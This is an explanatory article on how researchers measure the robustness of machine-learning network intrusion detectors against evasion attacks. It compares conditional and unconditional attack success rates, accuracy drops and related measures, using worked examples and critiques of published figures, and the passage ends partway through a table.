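# Measuring the adversarial robustness of intrusion detectors: attack success rate, accuracy drop and the lack of a standard

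## Intrusion detectors, evasion attacks and the counts behind every measure

A network intrusion detection system (NIDS) is software that monitors network traffic and raises an alert when traffic appears malicious. Older systems compare traffic with signatures, which are hand-written descriptions of known attacks. Many newer ones use a classifier trained on examples, which can also catch attacks that have no signature yet. However, an attacker can alter malicious traffic until the classifier labels it benign. A detector's adversarial robustness is its ability to keep detecting attacks despite such changes. Researchers usually express it as an attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that succeed, or as a drop in an ordinary detection measure such as accuracy. Both are calculated from the same few counts of traffic caught and missed, but researchers can turn those counts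 into a percentage in more than one way.

### From packets to an alert

The first NIDS read the contents of packets. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2022) explain in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that many systems moved away from this because encryption hides the contents and inspecting every packet takes a lot of computing power. These systems instead use flows, which are sequences of packets that share the same source and destination address, source and destination port, and protocol. Network equipment can export short records of flows in standard formats such as NetFlow. Most research treats detection as classifying these records one at a time, according to a survey by El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues (2026), *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection*.

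Software then turns each flow into a list of numbers, called features. Researchers usually use CICFlowMeter, from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, which computes about 80 statistics per flow, including its duration, the number of packets sent each way, their sizes and the time between them. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) notes that lopsided packet counts often point to scanning or flooding. The gaps between packets also look different when a program rather than a person produces the traffic. Where a flow ends is partly a convention. TCP connections open and close with recognisable packets, but UDP has no such markers. *Flow-Based Detection and Identification of Zero-Day IoT Cameras* (2025) reports that CICFlowMeter cuts off both TCP and UDP flows after 600 seconds by default.

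The trained model takes the features and returns a score. It can learn to score from flows already labelled benign or malicious, or it can score how unusual the traffic is. Wu, Koshovyi and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *A Feature-Rich Embedded NIDS with eBPF/XDP*. Their detector, built with the telecoms company Ericsson, averages the features of all flows in a short time window and scores the window with an Isolation Forest. This method repeatedly splits the data at random places and gives a high score to any point that is isolated after only a few splits. With either approach, a score beyond a set threshold produces an alert.

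The choice of that threshold changes nearly every figure calculated afterwards. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, applied several thresholds to one classifier's scores on an artificial test set of 2,000 cases. At a threshold of 0.568, the classifier found 78% of the positive cases and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the negative ones. At 0.280, it found 95% and wrongly flagged 19.3%.

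### How evasion works

An evasion attack changes malicious input after training is over, so that the classifier labels it benign. (A poisoning attack, by contrast, tampers with the training data.) The altered input is an adversarial example. Early cases, from 2004, concerned spam filters, according to the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), but many of the methods now in use come from image recognition. There the attacker wants a change too small for a person to notice, which is why researchers give the attack a perturbation budget. If x is the list of features and δ the change to it, then

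x′ = x + δ, with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here ε is the budget and p sets how the size of the change is measured. With p = ∞, the budget caps the change to each feature separately. With p = 2, it caps the straight-line distance between the old list and the new one. Researchers commonly rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1 first. If a flow can last from 0 to 600 seconds, a budget of ε = 0.05 with p = ∞ then lets the attacker lengthen or shorten the flow by up to 30 seconds and also move every other feature by up to a twentieth of its range. A budget of 0.05 is hard to interpret without the distance measure and the scaling.

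The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), a standard baseline, spends the whole budget in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

L is the classifier's error on the true label. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which changing each feature increases that error, and the attack moves each feature in that direction by the budget ε. Studies often repeat the attack at several values of ε. *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks* (2025), for example, gives results for FGSM from ε = 0 to ε = 0.1 in steps of 0.02.

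The attacker needs to know the model's internals to compute that gradient. An attack that uses full knowledge of the model is called a white-box attack. An attacker without such knowledge can send inputs to the detector and learn from its replies, which may be scores or only the final labels. NIST reports that recent query-based methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt that a real intruder would work this way, since the NIDS is one of the best-protected parts of a network and papers often assume that nobody notices the attempts.

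A transfer attack needs less contact with the target. The attacker trains a substitute model, uses full knowledge of it to build adversarial examples, and tries them on the real detector. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) used this approach, generating adversarial examples with eight attacks on one neural network and comparing fifteen detection models. Transfer attacks are less certain to work than direct ones because a change that fools the substitute may not affect the target, or may even make the flow look more suspicious to it.

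### Editing numbers and editing traffic

The formulas above change feature values directly, whereas a real attacker sends packets. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) gave the standard formal treatment of this difference. Let z be a real object, such as a program or a stretch of traffic, and let φ be the procedure that computes features from it, so that x = φ(z). A feature-space attack edits x, while a problem-space attack changes z to z′, from which the software computes new features φ(z′).

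In general, nobody can invert φ to turn a desired list of features into traffic that has them. An attacker who adds small packets to a flow to lower its average packet size also raises the packet count, and probably changes the byte rate and the gaps between packets. These by-products, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features, may help the evasion or undo it.

Much of the research on intrusion detection nevertheless stays in feature space. *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks* defends this practice by arguing that every problem-space attack ends up as some change in the features, so a test in feature space covers it. Such attacks do change the features, but the changes may exceed the ε that the researcher chose, so a detector can withstand the test and still miss them. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection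 Systems* (2026) also objects that feature-space attacks may produce features that match no traffic anyone could send.

### The four counts

To test a detector, researchers run it on flows whose true labels they know and count the outcomes. Take an invented test set of 10,000 flows, of which 9,000 are benign and 1,000 malicious. Its prevalence, the share of malicious samples, is 10%. With malicious traffic as the positive class, the usual convention, suppose the counts before any attack are these:

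| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 900 true positives (TP) | 100 false negatives (FN) | 1,000 |
| Benign | 90 false positives (FP) | 8,910 true negatives (TN) | 9,000 |

This table is a confusion matrix. All the common measures at a fixed threshold are arithmetic on its four cells:

| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all flows | 98.1% |
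| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 90.9% |
| Recall, or detection rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 90.0% |
| False alarm rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 1.0% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 90.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | ½ [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)] | 94.5% |
| Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) | (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)] | 0.894 |

Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of malicious flows that trigger an alert. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is closer to the lower value. Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct decisions in each class and weights the classes equally, regardless of their size. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between true and predicted labels. It ranges from −1 to 1, and random guessing has an expected value of 0.

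Accuracy is the most familiar of these measures and causes the most trouble. It is the average of the share of correct decisions in each class, weighted by class size. In the example, it is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 99% = 98.1%, with benign flows carrying nine tenths of the weight. A detector that never raised an alert would score 90% on this test set. *Developing a Transferable Federated Network Intrusion Detection System* (2025) makes this point with the same class mix.

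Accuracy is more misleading when positive cases are rarer. Another of Baygin and colleagues' artificial test sets had 10,000 cases, of which 100 were positive. A rule that always answered "negative" had an accuracy of 99.0%, while a model that found 80 of the 100 positive cases had 94.9%. Real classifiers can behave like the always-negative rule. In *Evaluating MCC for Low-Frequency Cyberattack Detection in Imbalanced Intrusion Detection Data*, Thiyagarajan and Williams (2025) trained a range of classifiers on a sample with 20,000 benign flows and 36 infiltration attacks. Several found none of the attacks and still had an accuracy of about 99.8%. One found all 36, with an accuracy of 99.995%. The difference in accuracy is less than a fifth of a percentage point, but the MCC is 0 for the classifiers that found no attacks and 0.986 for the one that found them all.

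Other test sets contain mostly attacks. Nawasra and Abualkibash (2026), in *Towards Lightweight IoT Intrusion Detection*, found that about 97.6% of the records in CICIoT2023, a public benchmark of attacks on connected devices, are malicious. A detector that flagged every record would be about 97.6% accurate but useless.

The other measures also have gaps. Recall ignores false alarms, so a detector that flags everything gets 100%. Precision depends heavily on prevalence. If the example detector kept its 90% recall and 1% false alarm rate on a network where one flow in 1,000 was malicious, its precision would drop from 91% to about 8%, so about eleven in twelve alerts would be false. El Mahdaouy and colleagues cite this effect, the base-rate fallacy, as a reason detectors with good test scores can still overwhelm analysts with alerts.

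F1 does not include true negatives, and its value depends on which class is treated as positive. The example detector's F1 is 90.5% with attacks as the positive class and 98.9% with benign traffic as the positive class. The MCC uses all four counts and is the same whichever class is positive. For these reasons, Chicco and Jurman (2020) prefer it to both F1 and accuracy in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*. However, the MCC changes with prevalence, and its formula gives 0/0 for a detector that never raises an alert. Baygin and colleagues leave the MCC undefined in that case. Chicco and Jurman argue from a limit that it should be 0, and Thiyagarajan and Williams also report 0.

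### One attack on 10,000 flows

Now an attacker alters all 1,000 malicious flows and leaves the benign ones alone. Of the 900 malicious flows that the detector caught before, 360 now evade it, and of the 100 that it missed, 10 now trigger an alert. An attacker who works from a substitute model may not know which flows the real detector already misses, and so has no reason to leave them unaltered.

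The paired outcomes for the malicious flows are:

| | Detected after | Missed after | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected before | 540 | 360 | 900 |
| Missed before | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total after | 550 | 450 | 1,000 |

The 90 false alarms and 8,910 true negatives stay as they were.

Two confusion matrices, one for the clean test and one for the attack, would supply only the totals in this table. Filling in the inner cells requires a record of whether each flow was detected in each test. A fall from 900 detections to 550 could come from either 350 evasions and no new detections or 450 evasions and 100 new detections. McNemar's test uses the same layout. Baygin and colleagues recommend it for comparing two classifiers on one test set, whereas here one classifier is tested on two versions of each malicious flow.

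Researchers could correctly report this single result as an attack success rate of 45% or 40%, a fall in recall of 39% or 35 percentage points, a fall in F1 of 26%, or a fall in accuracy of 3.5 points. *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (Alatwi and Morisset, 2021) reviews studies that use different measures, including accuracy, recall, detection rate and evasion rate. Without the counts, a reader comparing one percentage from each of two papers cannot tell whether a difference comes from the detectors or only from the formulas.

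## Attack success rate: what is counted, and out of what

To calculate an attack success rate (ASR), a researcher has to decide which flows count as attempts, what the detector must do for an attack to succeed, and how many times the attacker may try.

### Flows the detector missed before the attack

In the 10,000-flow example, the detector missed 450 of the 1,000 altered flows. The unconditional ASR divides one number by the other:

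450 / 1,000 = 45%

The 450 include 90 flows that the detector had missed all along. The conditional ASR leaves out the 100 flows missed in the clean test and counts evasions only among the 900 that the detector had caught:

360 / 900 = 40%

A short formula connects the two. Let r be the recall before the attack, c the conditional ASR, and m the share of originally missed flows that the detector still misses afterwards. Then

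unconditional ASR = r·c + (1 − r)·m

In the example, this is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.45. If the attacker changes nothing, c is 0 and m is 1, so the conditional ASR is 0%, but the unconditional ASR is 10% even though the attack has no effect.

The usual reason for choosing the conditional attack success rate, which covers only inputs the model classified correctly before the attack, is that errors the model already made do not inflate it. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of attacks on models that process sound, video and text, uses it for this reason. *PhantomCall* (2026) does the same for malware classifiers, counting only samples that the classifier first recognised as malicious. However, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a widely used guide to testing defences, that papers differ on whether the original input must be correctly classified.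 The name of the measure does not show which version a paper uses, either. According to *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on radar image recognition, "fooling rate", "attack success rate" and "error rate" have all referred to the same conditional measure.

There is also a good argument for the unconditional version. It equals 1 minus the recall under attack, so it gives the share of altered malicious traffic that gets through, which is what the owner of a network wants to know. A conditional ASR can make a poor detector look good. If a detector catches 10 malicious flows out of 1,000 and still catches those 10 under attack, its conditional ASR is 0%. *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (2025) does not use the term ASR and mainly reports recall under attack, which would be 55% in the earlier example.

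How much the choice of denominator matters depends on the detector and the attack. *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) reports the ASR with both denominators for one experiment. Weightless neural networks turn each input into a string of bits and look up groups of those bits in memory tables. The attack altered images of handwritten digits one pixel at a time, until the network gave a wrong answer or the attack had used 5,000 steps. With one bit per pixel, the ASR was 62.0% over all of the first 200 test images and 60.2% over those the network had classified correctly before the attack. These percentages fit 124 successes out of 200 and 115 out of 191, which means that nine of the images counted as successes were errors the network made without any attack. With six bits per pixel, the two rates were 95.0% and 94.8%.

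In that experiment every original error counted as a success, so m is 1 and the gap between the two rates is (1 − r)(1 − c), where r is now accuracy on the clean images. The gap was small because the network was accurate and the attack was strong. If a detector has a recall of 60% and an attack has a conditional ASR of 10%, the same formula gives a gap of 36 percentage points and an unconditional ASR of 46%.

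Coutinho and colleagues explicitly switch to an unconditional ASR for their experiments on network traffic. On CICIDS, a public collection of labelled traffic, one of their two model families missed an average of 85% of malicious samples after perturbation. Their tables do not give the share missed before perturbation, so readers cannot tell how much of the 85% the perturbation caused.

The counts in Hossain and Moriano (2026), *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, make that comparison possible. A Controller Area Network (CAN) connects the electronic control units inside a vehicle. Hossain and Moriano made small changes to the data bytes of recorded messages and tested five detectors, with an unconditional ASR as their measure. Four of their results for FGSM, the one-step gradient attack, look like this next to the miss rates before the attack:

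| Recorded attack and detector | Missed before FGSM | Missed after FGSM (the reported ASR) |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse light off, decision tree | 4,590 of 10,605 (43.3%) | 2,799 of about 6,390 (43.8%) |
| Reverse light on, decision tree | 273 of 15,195 (1.8%) | 273 of about 15,200 (1.8%) |
| Maximum speedometer, neural network | 4,226 of 17,221 (24.5%) | 3,152 of about 14,800 (21.2%) |
| Maximum coolant temperature, neural network | 88 of 88 (100%) | 6 of 6 (100%) |

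The totals after the attack are smaller, probably because Hossain and Moriano discard altered messages that break the protocol's rules. FGSM did not raise the miss rate by more than about half a percentage point in any of these four cases. The ASR of 100% in the last row is based on six messages. Hossain and Moriano describe it as a complete failure to detect manipulated messages, which is accurate, but the detector had already missed all 88 messages before the attack, so a conditional ASR would be 0/0. They also cite the rates above 43% for the "reverse light off" recording as evidence that all the models remain vulnerable to attack, although the decision tree missed 43% of those messages in the clean test.

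Projected gradient descent (PGD), a stronger attack, takes many small gradient steps from a random starting point. At the larger of two budgets, it raised the decision tree's miss rate on the "reverse light on" recording from 1.8% to 95%. The conditional and unconditional rates must be close in this case because the detector initially missed so little.

### Robust accuracy is not always the remainder

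Robust accuracy is accuracy measured on attacked inputs. According to *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, it equals 1 − ASR if and only if the attacker starts only from correctly classified inputs. Under that condition, an ASR of 40% means a robust accuracy of 60%.

As printed, their two formulas do not need this condition. Both divide by the total number of adversarial examples, one counting the misclassified and the other the correctly classified, so they always add up to 1. The condition matters when a study computes the ASR over correctly classified samples and the robust accuracy over all of them, which is easy to do by accident. In the 10,000-flow example:

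| Samples included | ASR | Accuracy under attack | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 malicious flows for both | 45% | 55% | 100% |
| The 900 caught before, for both | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| The 900 for ASR, all 1,000 for accuracy | 40% | 55% | 95% |
| The 900 for ASR, all 10,000 flows for accuracy | 40% | 94.6% | 134.6% |

In the third row, the missing 5 points come from the flows that the detector missed before the attack. If all 100 had stayed missed, the accuracy on malicious flows would have been r(1 − c) = 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%. The ten that the attack accidentally exposed raise it to 55%. (With these mixed denominators, the sum can also reach 100% by coincidence, when m happens to equal c.)

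The last row adds the 9,000 benign flows, which the attacker left alone. In tests by Coutinho and colleagues, accuracy and ASR added up to 100% on one dataset but not on another. Unlike in the table, their perturbation also changed benign traffic. On Bot-IoT, a public dataset made up almost entirely of attacks, one model family had an average accuracy of 93.4% after perturbation and an ASR of 6.6%. On CICIDS, the same family had an accuracy of 84.2% and an ASR of 85.2%. Subtracting that accuracy from 100% would have given an ASR of about 16%.

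### Which errors count as successes

An intruder wants the detector to classify malicious traffic as benign. Much of the literature on adversarial examples counts any misclassification as a success, as Dyrmishi and colleagues do in their general definition. The two criteria are equivalent for a detector with only two classes, as long as the attacker alters only malicious traffic. They differ when the detector also identifies the type of attack, because it may mistake a flood of traffic for a port scan and still raise an alert.

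ASR can be much higher if it counts any wrong class rather than only malicious records classified as normal. When the models of Coutinho and colleagues had to name the type of attack in Bot-IoT, one model family's average accuracy after perturbation was 32.3%. Since nearly all the records are attacks, an ASR that counted any wrong class would be about 68%, but only 1.9% of malicious records were classified as normal. Labelling an attack as the wrong type may delay the response, but the intrusion is still detected.

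Carlini and colleagues make a similar distinction for malware, where a defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign. Some studies use more than one success event. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, searched for a single change that an attacker could add to any flow. Their algorithm stops when the change has altered the detector's classification of a large enough share of the training data. This "fooling rate" includes benign flows, and it also counts malicious flows that the detector missed before the change but catches after it. In the 10,000-flow example, the attack changed 370 classifications, 360 in the attacker's favour and 10 against, so the fooling rate would be 3.7% of all flows, or 37% of the malicious ones. In their results, however, Zhang and colleagues report the share of malicious flows classified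 as benign, an unconditional ASR, which reached about 90% for their best attack.

An attacker may also want false alarms, for instance to wear out the people who answer them. Hossain and Moriano therefore report two rates. With each count taken only over altered messages, they are

ASR for missed attacks = FN / (TP + FN)

ASR for false alarms = FP / (TN + FP)

For the decision tree on the "reverse light on" recording, PGD at the larger budget gave an ASR of 95% for missed attacks and 1.4% for false alarms. The 1.4% still amounts to 4,497 false alarms, because the recording contains far more benign messages than malicious ones. If the study had pooled the two kinds of success, the ASR would have been about 6%, which describes neither result.

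Even a study that cares only about evasion needs the false alarm rate beside the ASR, since a detector that flags everything has an ASR of zero. Coutinho and colleagues found a milder form of this trade-off. Under FGSM, their standard models missed 48% of malicious samples and raised false alarms on 55% of normal ones. A more compact variant missed 52% and raised false alarms on 52%. By ASR alone the standard models are better, but some of that advantage may come from a greater readiness to raise alerts. (All these events concern the detector's answer only, and leave open whether the altered traffic still works as an attack.)

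### The threshold and the number of tries

The detector's alert threshold helps decide which attacks succeed. For a conditional ASR it also decides which flows enter the calculation.

Suppose the owner of the example detector makes it less sensitive to reduce false alarms. Before any attack, it now catches 700 malicious flows instead of 900. The 200 it no longer catches were borderline cases, most of which would have evaded it under attack anyway. After the attacker alters the flows, 245 of the 700 evade detection, and 290 of the 300 it already missed stay missed. The conditional ASR falls from 40% to 245 / 700 = 35% because the flows most likely to evade detection are no longer in the denominator. But the total number of altered flows the detector misses rises from 450 to 535.

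Comparing detectors by conditional ASR alone is therefore risky when their clean recall differs. Here, the problem would have been visible in the unconditional ASR, which rose from 45% to 53.5%. But unconditional ASR has the opposite weakness, because an owner can lower it by making the detector more sensitive and accepting more false alarms.

The number of tries allowed per sample can matter just as much. If each try had an independent 40% chance of success, an attacker with three tries would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.6³ = 78.4%. Real tries are rarely independent, because some flows are easy to disguise and others nearly impossible, so the true figure would usually be lower. In the digit experiment, Coutinho and colleagues counted a search of up to 5,000 steps as a single attempt. This is reasonable if the attacker can search in private and present only the final image.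 If every step queries a detector that someone is watching, the attack behind the 62.0% is much less practical.

Not every rate with a number attached to it concerns tries. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *EaTVul*, attacked models that look for security flaws in source code. They inserted pieces of code that do nothing into flawed programs until the model judged the programs safe. They first confirmed that the target model detected every test program, so their ASR is conditional. Some of their results are "top@k" rates, and a reader might take top@10 to mean that the attacker had ten tries at each program. In fact it is the success rate among the ten programs most vulnerable to the attack:

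| Programs included | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 most vulnerable | 100% |
| 10 most vulnerable | 92.5% |
| 15 most vulnerable | 85.8% |
| 20 most vulnerable | 79.8% |

These are averages over four datasets. The rate falls as k grows, whereas a success rate over k tries could only rise or stay level. If the rankings are nested, the figures imply a success rate of about 67% for the programs ranked 11th to 20th. A top@10 rate of 92.5% is therefore a poor guide to the success rate for an ordinary program. It also leaves out the search for the inserted code, in which a genetic algorithm combines pieces until one combination works against every program in a group. Liu and colleagues report top@k because some earlier studies do, and they give rates over all test cases elsewhere in the paper.

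### Attacks built on a substitute model

A transfer attack can fail at two stages, first on the substitute model and then on the real target. Dyrmishi and colleagues define the transfer rate over the inputs that succeeded against the substitute, so the denominator excludes those that failed there.

Coutinho and colleagues use this definition and also report the first stage, so a reader can put the two together. For one iterative gradient attack on the network with six bits per pixel, 93.79% of the altered images fooled the substitute. Of those, 39.68% also fooled the target. The share of all altered images that fooled both is

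0.9379 × 0.3968 = 37.2%

The end-to-end rate is 37.2% if the attacker presents only images that worked on the substitute. An attacker who presented every image might do slightly better, because some of the remaining 6.2% could fool the target by luck. The rate would then be between 37.2% and 43.4%. This is a conditional ASR because both stages start from images that the target first classified correctly.

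The correction is small here only because the attack nearly always fooled the substitute. If an attack fooled the substitute on 20% of samples, and 90% of those also fooled the target, its transfer rate would be 90% but its end-to-end rate would be only 18%. Alatawi divides successes against the target by all adversarial samples, whether or not they fooled the substitute. Her rates and the 39.68% therefore have different denominators, although both describe transfer attacks on a model the attacker could not inspect.

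### Averages over attacks and models

Alatawi's best defence against her eight transfer attacks trains a group of models on both ordinary and adversarial samples. It reduced the ASR to zero for seven of the attacks and to 0.27 for the eighth, ZOO, which estimates gradients by repeatedly querying a model. She reports an average of 0.03, which matches 0.27 / 8 = 0.034.

The average is correct, and it would fairly predict the success rate if attackers chose among these eight methods at random. An attacker who knew of the weakness would choose ZOO every time and succeed with 27% of samples, about eight times the average. The average also depends on which attacks the researcher included. Adding eight attacks that never worked would lower it to 0.017 without any change to the defence.

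Alatawi's abstract and conclusion give the average ASR without the defence as 0.41, but the results section gives 0.56. The paper's other numbers are consistent with 0.56. The test set had 230,879 ordinary malicious samples and 205,224 adversarial ones. On average, the undefended models caught 87% of the ordinary samples and 67% of the ordinary and adversarial samples combined. They therefore caught about 292,200 of the 436,103 samples, of which about 200,900 were ordinary. That leaves about 91,300 adversarial samples caught, or 44.5%, which gives an ASR of 0.555. An ASR of 0.41 would have put the combined recall at 74%, well above the reported 67%. The paper gives no calculation that leads to 0.41.

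A nearby percentage also looks wrong. Alatawi reports that adversarial training alone cut average ASR from 0.56 to 0.25, and calls this a reduction of 44.46%. The reduction is about 55%, and 44.46% is close to the share of the original ASR that remains.

Reporting the ASR of the most successful attack avoids the dilution. So does reporting the share of samples that at least one attack beats, which Carlini and colleagues recommend. They count a sample as defended only if every attack tried on it failed, and then average over the samples.

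Suppose two more attackers try their methods on the 900 flows that the example detector first caught. The original attack gets 360 of them past the detector, the second gets 180 and the third 90.

| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean of the three rates | 23.3% |
| Most successful attack | 40% |
| Beaten by at least one attack | between 40% and 70% |

The last figure depends on how many flows more than one attack succeeds on. If the second and third attacks succeed only on flows where the first also succeeds, it is 360 / 900 = 40%. If no two attacks succeed on the same flow, it is 630 / 900 = 70%. The overlap cannot be calculated from the three separate rates, so the researcher has to record the outcome of every attack on every flow. All the attacks must also start from the same flows. Alatawi's test had 25,653 adversarial samples per attack, about a ninth of the malicious test records, and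 her paper does not state whether the eight attacks altered the same records.

The share of flows beaten by at least one attack is the best of the three measures for a defender who wants to know the worst case. Adding an attack to the test never lowers this share, so a weak attack cannot make a defence look stronger. The measure assumes that the attacker can pick the right method for each flow. An intruder who had to try several versions on the live network would risk an alert with each failure, so the rate of the most successful single attack may be more realistic in that case.

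The mean can also make the wrong defence look best against a given attack. In Alatawi's tests, ensembles of ordinary models let through 98% of PGD samples, compared with 5% for adversarially trained models. But the ensembles did better against one version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that works. They let through 9% of those samples, compared with 39% for the adversarially trained models.

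Averaging over substitute models can hide a similar reversal. *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (2026) tested a defence for detectors of attacks on connected devices, against attackers who had trained four different substitutes. For the decision-tree detector, the defence raised the average detection rate from 52% to 60%. But attackers can choose their substitute, and against one who used a random forest, the detection rate fell from 50% to 39%, so the unconditional ASR rose from 50% to 61%.

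Finally, an average over types of attack depends on whether each type or each sample has equal weight. For Hossain and Moriano's decision tree under PGD at the larger budget, the ASR for missed attacks was 31%, 67%, 45%, 95% and 95% on five recordings. The plain mean, 67%, gives the recording with six altered messages the same weight as one with about 15,200. Pooling all the messages gives about 74%, but the largest recordings then dominate the result, and a detector could fail completely on a rare type of attack with almost no effect on the total.

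## Accuracy drop and related measures of decline

Whereas an ASR counts successful attempts, a drop measure compares a detector's score on ordinary test data with its score under attack. For any score M where higher is better,

absolute drop = M(clean) − M(attacked)

relative drop = [M(clean) − M(attacked)] / M(clean)

The absolute drop is in percentage points, and the relative drop is a percentage of the starting value. Some studies give the share that remains instead, which Coutinho and colleagues call retention. In the 10,000-flow example, the attack cut detections from 900 to 550 and left the benign flows alone:

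| Measure | Clean | Attacked | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.1% | 94.6% | 3.5 points | 3.6% |
| Precision | 90.9% | 85.9% | 5.0 points | 5.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 94.5% | 77.0% | 17.5 points | 18.5% |
| MCC | 0.894 | 0.662 | 0.232 | 26.0% |
| F1 | 0.905 | 0.671 | 0.234 | 25.8% |
| Recall | 90.0% | 55.0% | 35.0 points | 38.9% |

The largest percentage in the table is about eleven times the smallest, although every row describes the same attack.

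Papers do not always make clear whether a drop is in percentage points or relative to the clean score. *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* gives one detector's fall in recall from 84.3% to about 24.3% as "−59.99%", which is the fall in percentage points. The relative fall is 71%. The two figures are almost the same when the clean score is close to 100%. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, a neural network kept 95.5% accuracy after a "3.6% degradation", which implies a clean accuracy of about 99.1% on either reading.

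### How the traffic mix scales the drop

Let π be the prevalence, R the recall and S the share of benign flows that raise no alert. Then

accuracy = π·R + (1 − π)·S

If the attack does not affect the benign flows, S is the same in both tests and cancels out:

accuracy drop = π × recall drop

In the example this is 0.1 × 35 = 3.5 points. On a test set with equal numbers of benign and malicious flows, the same detector and the same attack would give a drop of 17.5 points. The next table keeps the recall at 90% before the attack and 55% after it, and the false alarm rate at 1%, and changes only the prevalence:

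| Prevalence | Accuracy drop | F1 drop | Relative F1 drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.035 points | 0.056 | 37.0% |
| 10% | 3.5 points | 0.234 | 25.8% |
| 50% | 17.5 points | 0.237 | 25.2% |
| 97.6% | 34.2 points | 0.238 | 25.1% |

The last row has the class mix of CICIoT2023, the benchmark of attacks on connected devices. An accuracy drop there would be nearly ten times the drop in the original example, even though the detector resists the attack equally well. F1 is steadier across the three lower rows. At very low prevalence, false alarms make up most of its denominator, so the clean F1 is only 0.15 and can fall by at most that much. Its relative drop then approaches the relative drop in recall. The drop in balanced accuracy is half the drop in recall at any prevalence, as long as the benign results stay the same.

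Under this formula, an attack that affects only malicious flows cannot lower accuracy by more than their share of the test set. Even if all 1,000 malicious flows in the example evaded detection, accuracy would be 89.1%, a drop of 9 points. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* reports that a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, fell from 99.98% accuracy to 26.8% under FGSM with a budget of 0.01. A drop of 73.2 points is possible only if attacks made up at least 73% of the test set or if the perturbation also changed results on benign traffic. The drop alone does not show which was the case, and only in the first could it be due entirely to evasion.

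### Evasions minus new detections

Recall is free of prevalence, but its drop is still a net figure. With r for the recall before the attack, c for the conditional ASR and d for the share of all malicious flows that the detector newly catches,

recall drop = r·c − d

In the example, r·c is 0.9 × 0.4 = 36%, and the ten newly detected flows make d equal to 1%, so recall drops by 35 points. If an attack hid 90 previously detected flows but led the detector to catch 90 previously missed ones, the recall drop would be zero, although the conditional ASR would be 10%.

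New detections are common in some experiments. In the automotive study, the attacker often had to build the perturbations on a substitute model, and these sometimes raised the target's recall. For an attack that gradually drives a vehicle signal to zero, one detector's recall rose from 51% to 68% after perturbation. *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* suggests that a perturbation can make an attack more conspicuous. This is plausible in general, but here the average change to a packet rounds to 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is very little to explain a 17-point rise. A difference between the packets used in the two tests could also have caused it. A drop measures the effect of an attack only if both scores come from the same traffic.

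### Dividing by the original detection rate

One of the early studies of evasion in this field reported a relative drop in recall under a name of its own. Lin, Shi and Xue (2018), in *IDSGAN*, trained a pair of neural networks to disguise malicious records. One network altered the records, while the other learned to imitate the target detector and guided the first. Their evasion increase rate (EIR) is

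EIR = 1 − (detection rate on altered attacks / detection rate on original attacks)

In the 10,000-flow example it is 1 − 55/90 = 38.9%. Dividing the identity for the recall drop by r shows how it relates to the conditional ASR:

EIR = c − d/r

The EIR is therefore never higher than the conditional ASR, and the two are equal if the detector still misses every flow it missed before the attack. When a paper gives only the two detection rates, the EIR is useful as a lower bound on the conditional ASR.

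Lin and colleagues describe the EIR in words as the rate of increase in undetected malicious examples, which is a different quantity. In the example, undetected flows rise from 100 to 450, an increase of 350%.

The EIR has a serious weakness when the detector was poor to begin with. Lin and colleagues tested seven detectors on NSL-KDD, an old benchmark of labelled connections. The detectors caught 73% to 85% of denial-of-service records before alteration, but only 0.6% to 13% of records in a group of attacks that seek unauthorised access to a machine. Lin and colleagues put the low rates down to the small number of such records in the training data. Four of their results show what this does to the measure:

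| Attack and detector | Detected before | Detected after | Fall in points | EIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service, support vector machine | 82.37% | 0.04% | 82.33 | 99.95% |
| Unauthorised access, support vector machine | 0.68% | 0.00% | 0.68 | 100% |
| Unauthorised access, naive Bayes, more features fixed | 6.19% | 4.96% | 1.23 | 19.87% |
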